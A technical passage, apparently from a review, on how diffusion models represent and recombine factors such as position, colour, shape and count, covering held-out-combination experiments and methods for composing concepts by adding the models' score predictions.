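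The orthogonality and parallelism tests come from Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*. An experimenter holds x fixed and varies y, which traces a ring in the activations, and finds the plane that best contains the ring. Doing this for every x, and then for every y with x varying, gives two families of planes. The orthogonality test measures the angles between planes. The parallelism test takes a direction h from one plane, projects it onto another plane with the matrix PPᵀ, and computes what is left over:

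r = ‖h − PPᵀh‖².

The result is 0 for parallel planes and 1 for perpendicular planes. On a Clifford torus, planes from the same family are parallel and planes from different families are perpendicular.

Cueva and colleagues had found almost exactly this in a recurrent network (one that carries its activity forward in time) that they trained to remember the orientations of two lines. The network's participation ratio was close to 2 after the first line and close to 4 after the second, and the results of both tests matched the Clifford torus.

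### A position coded almost like a category

The diffusion model's activations matched a Clifford torus only in part. Their participation ratio rose early in training, then fell and settled at about 7. The four strongest directions came to stand out, with one ring in the first and third components and another in the second and fourth. Planes from different families were mostly perpendicular, so the activations represented x and y separately. But planes from the same family were also nearly perpendicular, whereas on a Clifford torus they would be parallel.

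Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model codes position somewhat like a category. They call this coding "hyper-factorized", meaning that the model separates the factors and also the values within each factor. Neighbouring values must still overlap considerably, because 32 positions per coordinate with fully perpendicular codes would give a participation ratio of 62.

The parallelism test can also be read as evidence of a partly conjunctive code. The test compares the ring of y positions at one x with the ring at another. In an exact sum of a code for x and a code for y, changing x shifts the whole ring without tilting it, so the rings stay parallel however the codes for the x values are arranged. Tilted rings therefore mean that the code for y changes somewhat with x. Since the four strongest directions contain one ring per coordinate for the whole canvas, the model must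 also reuse part of its code at every position. Measuring the share of variance that sums explain, as Uselis and colleagues did in encoders, would show how large that part is.

The difference in outputs may explain why a diffusion model departs from the Clifford torus and the recurrent network didn't. Two spots that don't overlap share no dark pixels, so their images, treated as vectors of darkness values, are perpendicular whether the spots are ten pixels apart or fifteen. A network trained to produce such images may therefore represent distant positions as unrelated. The recurrent network was trained to output the sine and cosine of each angle, which vary smoothly and together trace out a Clifford torus. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cueva and colleagues got similar results when they changed the output format.

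### Composing without interpolating

A model with a category-like code should be able to combine familiar x and y values in new pairs. But it should struggle to interpolate to an x it has never seen, such as drawing x = 16 after training on 15 and 17, because it can't work out a missing category from its neighbours.

For this test Liang and colleagues mostly used crosses instead of spots. Let g be a bell-shaped curve centred on the requested coordinate. The darkness of a pixel is then

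cross: ½·[g(x) + g(y)]  spot: g(x)·g(y).

A cross is the sum of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe, and a spot is their product. The researchers removed every cross with x or y between 13 and 19, which left two empty bands, one down the canvas and one across it. When they asked for a cross at x = 16 and a familiar y, the model generally placed the horizontal stripe correctly but misplaced the vertical one. In the horizontal band it misplaced the horizontal stripe instead, and where the bands meet it misplaced both.

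An unfamiliar x therefore didn't disturb y, which is evidence that the model encodes the two coordinates separately. Strict compositional generalisation, however, requires new pairings of familiar values. The researchers tested this by adding pictures of single stripes to the training data, including stripes at positions 13 to 19. The model had then seen every value of each coordinate but no crosses in the empty bands, and it drew crosses there accurately.

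A model trained only on single stripes usually drew just one of the two stripes when asked for a cross. Adding a few pictures in which a crossing was only partly visible at the edge of the canvas made it do at least as well as the model trained on many complete crosses. Training on stripes also helped with spots. A model trained on both placed up to 70% of spots in the empty bands within a pixel of the target in both directions, and it did about as well with only a fifth of the spot pictures.

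The format of the picture mattered more than the main result suggests. In another test, the researchers removed only a square block of combinations from the training set, so every x and every y still appeared in it. For crosses, accuracy stayed fairly high at all block sizes. For spots, accuracy fell as the block grew, slowly if the block was in the middle of the canvas and quickly if it was in a corner. The models were thus much better at composing x and y when the picture was the sum of a part for x and a part for y.

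Interpolation accuracy declined gradually as the gap in x widened. Neighbouring stripes overlap, so stripes inside a narrow gap contain little that is entirely new to the model.

Other diffusion models have filled much wider gaps. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, trained a model on pictures of a white circle in either the left fifth or the right fifth of the canvas. They then used a classifier to steer generation towards "left" and "right" at the same time. About 78% of the circles landed in the unseen middle. The middle makes up 60% of the canvas, so this doesn't show precise placement, but a model that could only reproduce its training positions would have put no circles there. The same method produced faint smiles from a model trained on faces that were either clearly smiling or clearly not smiling.

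The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Liang and colleagues required an exact coordinate and counted a miss of one pixel as a failure. Deschenaux and colleagues accepted any intermediate value, and they report that reliably hitting a narrow range of values is not yet possible. A diffusion model can evidently draw a spot where its training images had none, even if its code for position can't be used to place the spot at a chosen point in that gap.

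### How much data, and why learning starts abruptly

Liang and colleagues measured how many pictures a model needed to reach 60% accuracy on canvases of different widths N. The number grew roughly as N² with spots alone and roughly as N with stripes added. These rates match the rough counts for a conjunctive code (Nᴷ) and a factorised code (K×N) when K, the number of factors, is two. With two factors, the gain is only from quadratic to linear growth, though the paper calls it exponential.

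The models also tended to go from failure to success over a fairly small range of training-set sizes. Liang and colleagues propose an explanation from percolation theory, the part of physics that studies when scattered pieces link up into a connected whole. They treat each training spot as a disc and call two spots connected if they overlap enough. When there are few spots, they form isolated clusters, and the model can't learn how the clusters are positioned relative to one another. Above a critical density, most spots suddenly belong to a single cluster, and the model can learn a map of the whole canvas. If this explanation is right, the model should need fewer examples when the spots are wider, because wider spots overlap more.

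To test it, the researchers took 1,024 grid positions, trained models on different fractions of them with spots of different widths, and kept the total amount of training constant. Wider spots did need fewer examples. The details fitted less well:

- The narrowest spots were about a pixel wide and never connected in the simulation, yet models learned them from 80% or 90% of the positions. The researchers suggest that the noise added in training smears these spots out and makes them effectively wider.
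- Accuracy varied a lot, especially for narrow spots with a spread of 0.3 or 0.5 pixels, and the transition was gradual, as it was in the simulation.
- The simulation depends on how much overlap counts as a connection, and the researchers chose the value that best matched their results.

The trend is real, but any account in which a network learns a position partly from its neighbours would predict it. Percolation theory specifically predicts a critical density, and the experiments don't locate one independently of the fitted threshold.

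### Factorised inputs that a network mixes again

Perhaps receiving x and y as separate vectors was enough to make the diffusion models compose. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, using an even simpler system, a decoder that turns the two coordinates into a 28-by-28 picture of a spot in one pass, without denoising. They left a square block of combinations out of training and gave the decoder coordinates in several formats, all with separate inputs for x and y.

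The decoder failed with every format. When asked for a spot inside the missing block, it drew several spots, some with the right x and some with the right y. The researchers could closely reproduce such a picture by adding two of the decoder's own outputs, one for the requested x with the y input averaged over the training set, and one for the requested y with x averaged. The decoder had in effect memorised whole pictures and was superposing those that shared a coordinate with the request. The researchers describe this with a similarity function,

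K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓ·κᵧ,

where κₓ is 1 if two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for y. K is 1 if either coordinate matches. A purely conjunctive memory would need both to match, and a network that composed properly would draw a single spot at the intersection. This decoder did neither: it used the two coordinates independently, but each one retrieved complete pictures instead of contributing a part.

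To see where the separation was lost, the researchers measured at each layer how the activations moved when x or y changed slightly. Let gₓₓ and gᵧᵧ be the squared sizes of the two movements and gₓᵧ their inner product. The factorisation score is

1 − |gₓᵧ| / (|gₓₓ| + |gᵧᵧ|),

which is 1 if the movements are perpendicular and ½, its lowest possible value, if they are equal in size and parallel. The score declined from layer to layer. The layers also stretched or compressed the space around the missing block, and the researchers argue that this warping mixes x and y again as the network fits its complete grid of inputs to a set of pictures with a hole in it.

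The evidence for superposition is stronger than the evidence that warping causes it. Fully connected networks failed in a similar way, although they warped the missing region in the opposite direction. In another experiment, the researchers trained a decoder to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, it produced a faded blend of the pictures at 160° and 200°, although its activations stayed smooth and showed no obvious distortion. A network can therefore superpose memorised pictures instead of rotating the digit properly, even when its code for angle is smooth and not warped much.

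One of the two remedies that worked gave each value of x and each value of y its own image-shaped embedding and added penalties that favoured simple patterns in these embeddings. The embeddings turned into stripes, and the decoder could then draw spots in the missing block. A penalty on the number of patterns per embedding helped little on its own. A penalty on variation along the rows and columns helped much more but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties worked best. Since a stripe is uniform in one direction, these penalties come close to building the solution into the network.

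The other remedy was to add stripes to the training data, as in the diffusion experiments. The number of training pictures needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³ for decoders trained on spots alone, but in proportion to N for decoders trained on stripes and a few spots. With both remedies, the network learned to draw x and y as separate patterns in image space before combining them. The paper's term for this is "forced rendering".

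The two sets of experiments gave different results for models trained only on stripes. The decoder drew crosses, but the diffusion model drew a single stripe. Denoising may be the reason. A diffusion model learns what probable pictures look like, so if every training picture has one stripe, each denoising step will make a faint second stripe fainter. A decoder that works in one pass does not do this and can add its two responses.

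The 2025 decoder experiments also limit what we can infer from the torus. They show that a code can be factorised at one layer and mixed at a later one, and the diffusion study took its activations from a single intermediate layer. Perpendicular codes for x and y therefore don't guarantee a correct picture. They were informative in the diffusion models because the study also tested the images those models generated.

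### From coordinates to prompts

Using explicit coordinates instead of text rules out failures of the text encoder, but it also removes much of what makes prompts difficult. The word "left" covers many positions, a prompt doesn't supply a separate input for each factor, and a picture with one spot doesn't test whether a model can match attributes to the right objects. Position is also an unusual factor, because spots at two different positions can share no pixels, while spots of two different colours can cover exactly the same pixels. A category-like code for x therefore doesn't imply one for colour, and in FLUX.1's compressed image representation, hue varied smoothly around a circle.

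How well a model generalises can depend on the format of its conditioning, and this also holds for pictures with several objects. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained diffusion models with the same architecture on the same rendered scenes of one to three simple objects, then tested them on scenes with more. One model received the locations as a grid laid over the scene, with the number of objects in each cell, and it could at least sometimes draw every number of objects up to seven in the right places. Another received a list of coordinates in randomly chosen slots, and it failed beyond three objects. The list contained the same locations, but the model had to learn how each pair of numbers corresponds to a place in the picture.

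In the model that succeeded, the score at each point depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby conditions. Bradley then built this restriction into the architecture, which raised the list-conditioned model's limit from three objects to nine. This is causal evidence that how a network uses its conditioning determines whether it can recombine parts. As in the forced-rendering experiments, the models could recombine parts once they handled each condition in the space of the picture.

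A prompt is much more like the list than the grid. Bradley examined SDXL, an open text-to-image model from Stability AI, using a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat side by side, in that order from left to right. Blanking out a word changed the score by almost the same amount in different parts of the picture, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the positions requested.

The model's activations showed some separation between kinds of concept. Bradley measured how each of 24 concepts, including animals, art styles and foods, shifted the activations at the start of denoising. The average cosine similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 between concepts of the same kind and 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts of different kinds, where perfectly separate codes would give 0. The ratio of the two similarities was 1.4 to 1.6, only slightly sharper than the 1.42 found in the pixels themselves. A smaller model trained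 on a known collection of photographs had similar ratios, and it could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination absent from its training data.

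## Training with some combinations left out

Bradley could check that the cow and the candlestick were a new combination, but this is much harder when a model has been trained on billions of captioned pictures. Most research on compositional generalisation therefore uses small models and artificial pictures. Researchers choose the factors and their values, train a model on some of the combinations, and test whether it can generate the rest.

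The training combinations have to include every value of each property, because drawing an unfamiliar value is a different and harder task than pairing familiar ones. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw objects of varying size and position, with three quarters of the combinations in the training set. The models got the size right in 99.7% of pictures when the request was a new pairing of familiar values, but in only 21.8% when the requested size was outside the training range.

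Researchers commonly measure how demanding a test is in two ways. Okawa and colleagues use concept distance, the number of factors in which a combination differs from the nearest combination in the training set. Sethi's group uses coverage, the share of all combinations that the training set contains. The two measures can give different results. With only two factors, every held-out combination is at distance 1, because for a held-out red sphere, the training set always contains another red object that differs only in shape. A ten-by-ten grid with 90 cells in training therefore has the same concept distance as one with 20, although it is much easier in practice.

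Collections of real photographs seldom include every possible combination of attributes. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses every combination for coloured digits, with 120 for training and 40 for testing. For celebrity faces, it uses 14 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or having a beard. These allow 16,384 combinations, of which the experiment uses 74 that actually occur, 51 for training and 23 for testing.

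### Near combinations first

Okawa and colleagues trained their models on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle. Three of the remaining combinations are at distance 1, meaning that they differ from the nearest training combination in one factor. The fourth, a small blue triangle, is at distance 2.

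The models learned the combinations in order of distance. By the fourth pass through the 5,000 training pictures, shapes and sizes were roughly right, but nearly everything was red until about the tenth pass. Blue appeared in the combinations at distance 1 around the twentieth pass, and in the small blue triangle only around the fortieth. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth factor, accuracy again rose at distance 1 first, then at 2, then at 3.

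The paper links the late arrival of blue to most training pictures being red. But most were also large, and most were circles, so frequency alone can't explain why colour came last.

The researchers scored each picture with three classifiers, one for each factor, and multiplied the probabilities that the classifiers gave to the requested values. Suppose that for the small blue triangle these are 0.95 for shape, 0.95 for size and 0.10 for colour. Their product is 0.09 and their average is 0.67. If colour then improves to 0.90, the product rises to 0.81 but the average rises only to 0.93. A model that has been improving steadily on every part can therefore seem to learn the whole combination suddenly.

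A simple calculation in the paper extends this to learning over time. If a model has a probability p of learning each ability in any one time step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all n abilities after t steps is

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ]ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, a single ability has a 65% chance of being in place after 10 steps, but the chance that all three are in place is 28%. After 20 steps, these chances are 88% and 68%. It takes 22 steps to reach a 90% chance for one ability, 32 for three and 44 for ten, so each further ability adds less delay than the one before.

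The sudden rise is partly a result of how the researchers measured success, because they defined the score as a product. Their data show that colour was the bottleneck, since the classifier for colour was the last to improve. The calculation also assumes that the abilities are independent, which the data don't establish. Testing this would require comparing the share of pictures with every factor right against the product of the shares with each individual factor right.

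A further experiment shows that independence can fail badly. The researchers again trained on four combinations, and every value appeared at least once, but the only small objects were blue triangles. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. In principle the four combinations were sufficient. If the model's code were an exact sum, the step from large to small would be

v(small blue triangle) − v(large red triangle) − v(large blue circle) + v(large red circle).

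The model had evidently not found this solution, and it treated "small" and "triangle" as a single concept. Further training on small circles, a missing combination, didn't repair the error, and the new pictures overwrote what the model had learned before.

On photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as factors, the model also learned combinations mostly in order of distance. It learned one held-out combination before the training combinations, which the researchers attributed to the larger number of women in the collection.

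### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

In a follow-up, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied why models learn some factors before others. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue ones. They then plotted each model's progress in a "concept space" with one axis for each factor. For the small blue circle, the horizontal axis measures how accurately the model draws the colour, and the vertical axis measures how accurately it draws the size. A model that draws both accurately is plotted in the top right corner.

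The researchers varied the contrast between red and blue, and the difference between large and small. The larger the difference a factor made to the pixels, the faster the model learned it. They call this quantity the concept signal, and define it as

σᵢ = |∂G/∂zᵢ|,

where G is the process that produces the pictures and zᵢ is the value of factor i. It also determined the path through concept space. If size had the stronger signal, a model asked for a small blue circle first drew something close to a small red one, and if colour had the stronger signal, it drew something close to a large blue one. After this detour towards a training combination, the path turned sharply towards the correct corner.

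Park's group suspected that the turn marked the moment when the model had separated the two factors, even though its pictures were still wrong. They took saved copies of the model from different points in training and tried two ways of drawing out the missing combination. The first was to exaggerate the request. Since the model received colours as numbers for red, green and blue, they could replace the usual blue of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) with stronger blues up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The other method changed the vector h into which the network converts the request, by adding a direction for "blue" and subtracting one for "large":

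h′ = h + α·h(blue) − β·h(large).

Both methods worked in all five training runs from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary prompts, some runs needed about 8,000 steps and others never succeeded. Someone testing the model with ordinary prompts at 7,000 steps would have concluded that it could not combine small with blue, although its generator could already do so when given a stronger signal.

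The researchers tried several strengths of each intervention and, for the exaggerated prompts, reported the best result, which favours this method over ordinary prompts. But no strength worked before the turn, so the network must have changed at about that time. It is less certain what changed. The researchers also took the layers that process the request from the end of training and inserted them into an earlier copy of the model, which produced the right picture in some runs but not in others. In the runs where this worked, the generator was ready first, and the model spent the rest of training learning to translate ordinary requests into a form that the generator could use.

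A similar gap appeared in a model trained on photographs of men with and without hats, and of women without hats. In two million training steps, it never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts. It could draw them when the researchers intervened on its internal vectors, with accuracy rising after about half a million steps.

Incomplete captions can widen the gap. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from some captions of red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle, which it had never seen. As they removed the word more often, the triangle changed from blue to purple and finally to red. With half of the captions incomplete, ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked in all five after about 1,000. Captions rarely mention the colour of a strawberry, which may be why the paper's image generator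 drew a red one when asked for a yellow one.

A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks reusable parts. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw blue pandas, it may have lacked a separate code for the animal's colour, or the prompt may have activated that code too weakly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by intervening on the code.

### Ten-by-ten grids and more than one object

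These experiments had one object per picture and two values per factor. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, by Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), uses larger grids and pictures with several objects. Large text-to-image models often exceed 80% accuracy on prompts with one object, but fall below 50% on prompts with several, and the researchers wanted to know how much of this comes from the training data. They built a collection of computer-rendered scenes called MOSAIC, which covers three tasks:

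- Attribution: a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.
- Counting: one to ten spheres, all in the same one of ten colours.
- Spatial relations: a brown sphere and a second sphere in one of ten colours, which lies in one of ten directions from the brown one.

Each task is a ten-by-ten grid of pairs. The researchers removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals of the grid from training. A diagonal contains every row and every column exactly once, so each one removed leaves every value in the training set but with one fewer partner. With eight diagonals removed, 20 of the 100 pairs are left, and each value has two partners.

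The researchers trained two types of latent diffusion model, a U-Net like that of Stable Diffusion 2 and a smaller version of the transformer in Stable Diffusion 3, each with about 90 million parameters. The training sets had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 pictures, and stayed nearly the same size when pairs were removed. Separate classifiers evaluated 50 generated pictures for each request. These classifiers were almost perfect on real scenes that had been compressed and decoded.

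The researchers first tested whether the models could learn the individual concepts with nothing held out. In this simpler version, the objects in the counting and spatial tasks did not vary in colour. Accuracy on attribution and spatial relations was over 90% at every training set size, even when some values were much rarer than others. Counting was harder. With 2,000 pictures the models were almost perfect, but only because they had memorised the training set. With 10,000 they could no longer memorise everything and had not learned to count either. The U-Net always drew one object correctly, but drew ten correctly in only 44% of cases. With 100,000 pictures, accuracy recovered to 96.2%.

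On the 10,000 pictures, the U-Net counted best after about 2,000 training steps. With longer training it drew too few objects more and more often, even though its training loss kept falling and its pictures stayed sharp. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* reports that models trained on a moderate amount of data produce images that are coherent locally but not as a whole, which fits this result because a count is a property of the whole picture. Fixing each object to its own region greatly improved counting. In a more realistic version with cars on varied backgrounds, accuracy after training on 10,000 pictures was 70.0% with random positions and 99.2% with fixed regions.

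Accuracy on unseen pairs fell in all three tasks as the researchers removed more diagonals. It fell least for attribution and most steeply for spatial relations, although the models remained accurate on the spatial pairs they had seen. Larger training sets raised accuracy on unseen pairs but didn't prevent the decline. With the U-Net, accuracy dropped sharply once more than half of the pairs were missing, and it collapsed for counting and spatial relations. Longer training didn't help with either design.

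The errors also differed between tasks. With five diagonals missing, the transformer confused similar colours in the attribution task, such as purple with red or blue, and its counting errors were usually off by one. Its spatial errors were scattered over many directions. Overlap between the codes for neighbouring values would produce colour and counting errors like these, as in the theory of identification and generalisation. But the model distinguished these colours in pairs it had seen in training, so overlap between the codes for single values can't be the only cause.

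Poorly separated conditioning was not the main cause either. The researchers replaced the model's request encoder with one they had already trained to keep the values apart. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved only slightly with the U-Net and more noticeably with the transformer, where CLIP's text encoder gave a similar gain. In every case, accuracy still declined as more pairs were removed from training. Similarly, the decoders studied by Liang's group mixed factors that they had received separately.

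The researchers ran a comparable test with ten kinds of object, including dogs, laptops and bicycles, in scenes where one object could partly hide another. They trained models on some pairs of objects and then asked them to draw the remaining pairs. As the researchers removed more pairs from the training data, the models often drew only one of the two objects, or a wrong second one.

The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures for counting and for spatial relations. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose during training for spatial relations but fell for counting, even though the training loss decreased for both. This supports the finding that counting is unstable when data are scarce. The researchers tested the model on the prompts it had trained on, so the results don't show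 how it handles unseen combinations. Spatial relations could therefore improve here and still be the hardest task when pairs were left out of training.

### Why results with one object look better

Sethi and colleagues used the same method for many pairs of factors, so their results make it less clear that diffusion models can recombine the properties of one object but not those of several. Their models were transformers that worked directly on pixels. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairings of familiar values, averaged over six training runs, when the training set covered about 25%, 50% or 75% of the combinations.

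| Factors varied | Factor scored | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6 | 83.7 | 46.4 |

Colour and shape, the usual choice for demonstrations, is the easiest pair in the table. Position and shape also involve a single object, yet at 25% coverage the models drew the right shape only about one time in eight. With enough coverage, though, they could combine colour with the number of objects. Shape and count was the only pair for which neither factor improved with coverage. In most of the failed pictures for this pair, objects touched and the scoring program treated them as one object of the wrong shape, so the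 models may have had more trouble with spacing than with shape.

The number of partners each value has in training seems to matter more than the number of pictures. In a separate experiment with 4 or 8 shapes and 8 or 16 colours, Sethi's group found that accuracy on unseen pairs was about 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, 59% to 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Every case used about 15,000 pictures. In MOSAIC, each value has nine partners when one diagonal is removed, five when five are removed, and two when eight are removed. Much of the collapse at eight diagonals could therefore also happen with a single object. Uselis and colleagues had proved that two combinations per value are enough for a readout if the codes are exact sums, so these models either had not learned such codes from the pairs they saw or could not use them to generate images.

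The models of Okawa's and Park's groups nevertheless succeeded when some values had only one partner. One likely reason is the format of the request. Park's models received a colour as numbers for red, green and blue, which varied a little from picture to picture. They could therefore treat colour as a quantity and learn how changing the numbers changes the picture. MOSAIC gives every colour a separate label, so the model has to learn ten unrelated signals. Jeong and colleagues make the related point that continuous attributes cover the space of combinations densely, while everyday captions don't. Okawa's and Park's models also had only two values per factor, so they had just one change to learn for each.

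Details of training can also affect recombination. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports 99% accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour, but only when the model received its conditioning throughout training. Developers often withhold conditioning for part of the training so that they can strengthen the effect of the prompt later, but doing so severely harmed recombination in this case. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* suggests that it also matters whether the training objective is continuous or discrete.

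With the same number of pairs missing, performance declined faster on spatial relations than on attribution, so coverage doesn't explain all the difficulty that multiple objects add. In the attribution task, a model can colour the sphere and the cube separately, each in its own part of the picture. But a direction relative to the brown sphere doesn't correspond to a fixed place, because the sphere can be anywhere. Jeong's group gave each direction a fixed place by keeping the brown sphere at the centre, yet the models improved only modestly at directions and became worse at colours. The difficulty of relations must therefore have another source as well.

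### What a correct picture leaves open

If a model reliably draws held-out combinations, its code can't be purely conjunctive, but this doesn't show that the code has a separate part for each factor. In most of these experiments, the model received the factors as separate inputs, so it only had to avoid completely mixing them. A network can also recover each factor's value from a code that isn't a sum of separate parts, as Uselis and colleagues found in image classifiers.

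Sethi and colleagues describe a code that looks better separated than it is. They trained one model on 75% of the combinations of size, position, shape and colour, and it was 100% accurate on all four factors for unseen combinations of familiar values. When they requested positions outside the training range and kept the other three values familiar, colour accuracy stayed at 100%, but size fell to 79.5% and shape to 32.0%. An unfamiliar size had no effect on position, shape or colour. The model's handling of shape therefore depended on position, which the ordinary held-out test had not revealed.

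## Combining concepts by adding the model's predictions

In the experiments with held-out combinations, the model was usually given the whole combination at once. A sampler can also run the model on each concept separately and add the predictions at every denoising step, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022. If the model treats two concepts independently, the sampler should be able to generate combinations this way that the model gets wrong when given both concepts at once.

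Adding a model's separate predictions for each concept can sometimes help it produce combinations missing from its training data. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, trained models on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, then requested 300 pictures of each of eight pairs left out of training. When asked for both digits together, a diffusion model got at least one wrong in 323 of the 2,400 pictures. When the sampler added separate predictions for the left and right digits, that number fell to 171. For a flow-matching model, it fell from 158 to 99. Adding predictions requires running the model three times per step instead of two, but doing so for only the first 15% of the steps raised the diffusion model's accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%.

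### Where the rule comes from

Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x, and p(x | A) its probability among pictures that show concept A. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | A, B) ∝ p(x)·p(A, B | x),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". Suppose that A and B are independent given the picture, so that for anyone who can see the picture, learning that A applies says nothing more about B. Then p(A, B | x) splits into p(A | x)·p(B | x), and applying Bayes' rule to each part gives

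p(x | A, B) ∝ p(x)·[p(x | A) / p(x)]·[p(x | B) / p(x)].

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the constant, which leaves

s_AB = s + (s_A − s) + (s_B − s).

Here, s is the background score, usually the model's prediction without a prompt, and each bracket is the change that one concept makes to it. The terms in this sum are predictions about the picture, whereas the sums that describe text embeddings add concept vectors. Multiplying a bracket by a number above 1 strengthens that concept. Subtracting the bracket is an approximate way to exclude the concept.

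### Why the sampler can miss the product

At any fixed noise level, the summed score is exactly the score of a product of noisy distributions. But sampling from the product of the clean distributions requires the score of that product after noise is added. Adding noise to two distributions and then multiplying them generally gives a different result from multiplying them first. The two results agree when there is no noise, but by then the sampler has already followed the wrong directions at higher noise levels.

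In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of the error for bell curves. If two curves centred on zero have variances of 0.1 and 10, combining them with a weight of one half each should give a variance of about 0.2. A sampler that uses the exact scores of both curves and adds no randomness of its own gives a variance of 1 instead. Better training can't remove this error, because the scores are already exact.

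Changing the sampler can make samples from the combined model more accurate. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) found that Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes many small random moves at each noise level, sampled simple products of distributions much more accurately than ordinary denoising. According to *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023), the intermediate distributions don't have to be correct, as long as they guide the samples towards the right distribution at zero noise. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) instead runs many candidate samples in parallel, repeatedly copying those that fit the product well and dropping those that don't.

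### What a correct combination should be

Even perfect sampling from the product may not give the desired picture. The product is zero wherever p(x | A) or p(x | B) is zero. If one model draws a single object on the left and another draws a single object on the right, both give zero probability to a picture with two objects, and so does their product. The derivation fails here because it treats "left and right" as a condition on some larger collection of pictures, and the training data contain no pictures that meet this condition.

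*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines success by whether the combination preserves a chosen aspect of each distribution. For each distribution pᵢ, the user chooses a function Πᵢ that extracts the aspect to preserve, such as the left half of the picture or its style. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition if, for every i, Πᵢ applied to pictures from p̂ has the same distribution as Πᵢ applied to pictures from pᵢ. In the example, the left halves of the combined pictures should look like left halves from the first model, and the right halves like right halves from the second. The definition allows pictures that neither model could produce alone, but it doesn't guarantee that such a distribution exists or is unique.

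The summed score achieves this under a condition that they call factorized conditionals. The pixels must divide into separate regions, Mᵢ for each concept and M_b for the rest, that are independent of one another in the background distribution p_b. Each concept may change only its own region:

pᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x inside Mᵢ)·p_b(x outside Mᵢ).

Substituting this into the product cancels the background in every region that a concept controls, which leaves

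p̂(x) = p_b(x inside M_b)·p₁(x inside M₁)·p₂(x inside M₂)···

With exact scores, ordinary denoising also samples this distribution correctly. Noise affects each pixel independently, so the regions stay independent at every noise level, and blurring and multiplying give the same result in either order. This works without specifying where the regions are.

### Two objects, in separate places or in the same place

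Suppose a picture has two places, left and right, and that in the background each is occupied with probability 0.01. Request A raises the probability for the left place to 0.99, and request B does the same for the right. For a picture with both places occupied, the rule gives

(0.99 × 0.01) × (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

A picture with both objects is unlikely under each request alone, but it is much more unlikely under the background distribution, and dividing by that distribution corrects for this. The combined distribution has both objects 98% of the time.

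Now suppose the picture has only one place, which can hold a dog, a horse or nothing. In the background it is empty with probability 0.98 and holds either animal with probability 0.01. The request for a dog gives the dog 0.98 and each of the other outcomes 0.01, and the request for a horse does the same for the horse. The rule gives 0.98 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.98 to the dog, the same to the horse, and almost 0 to the empty place. After rescaling, half of the pictures have a dog and half have a horse. No picture has both, because both requests apply to the same place and it can hold only one animal.

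The choice of background matters as much as the requests. In the example with two places, replacing the nearly empty background with an equal mixture of the pictures from A and B gives both objects 49% of the time and neither object 49% of the time. Bradley and colleagues saw a similar failure in diffusion models trained on computer-rendered scenes with one object each. When they used the model's unconditional prediction as the background, as most earlier work had done, the result often had no objects. With empty scenes as the background instead, the sum could place several objects correctly, though the pictures got worse as the number approached nine and the objects began to overlap or cast shadows on one another.

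The unconditional prediction worked much better for models trained on scenes with one to five objects. In cluttered scenes, the rest of the picture depends little on whether any one object is present, so the average scene is close to a background with independent regions. These models could draw more than five objects, although with visible flaws. Everyday photographs are cluttered too, which may explain why the usual version of the rule often works in text-to-image models.

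### Styles, colours and competing subjects

An oil-painting style affects every pixel, so it has no region of its own. Bradley and colleagues extended their result to such cases by using groups of features instead of groups of pixels. If some smooth, reversible transformation of the picture gives features that meet the condition, the product is a projective composition in those features, even if nobody knows the transformation. But ordinary denoising is guaranteed to sample this composition only if the transformation is a rotation or reflection of the pixel space. Other transformations distort the noise so that it no longer affects the features independently.

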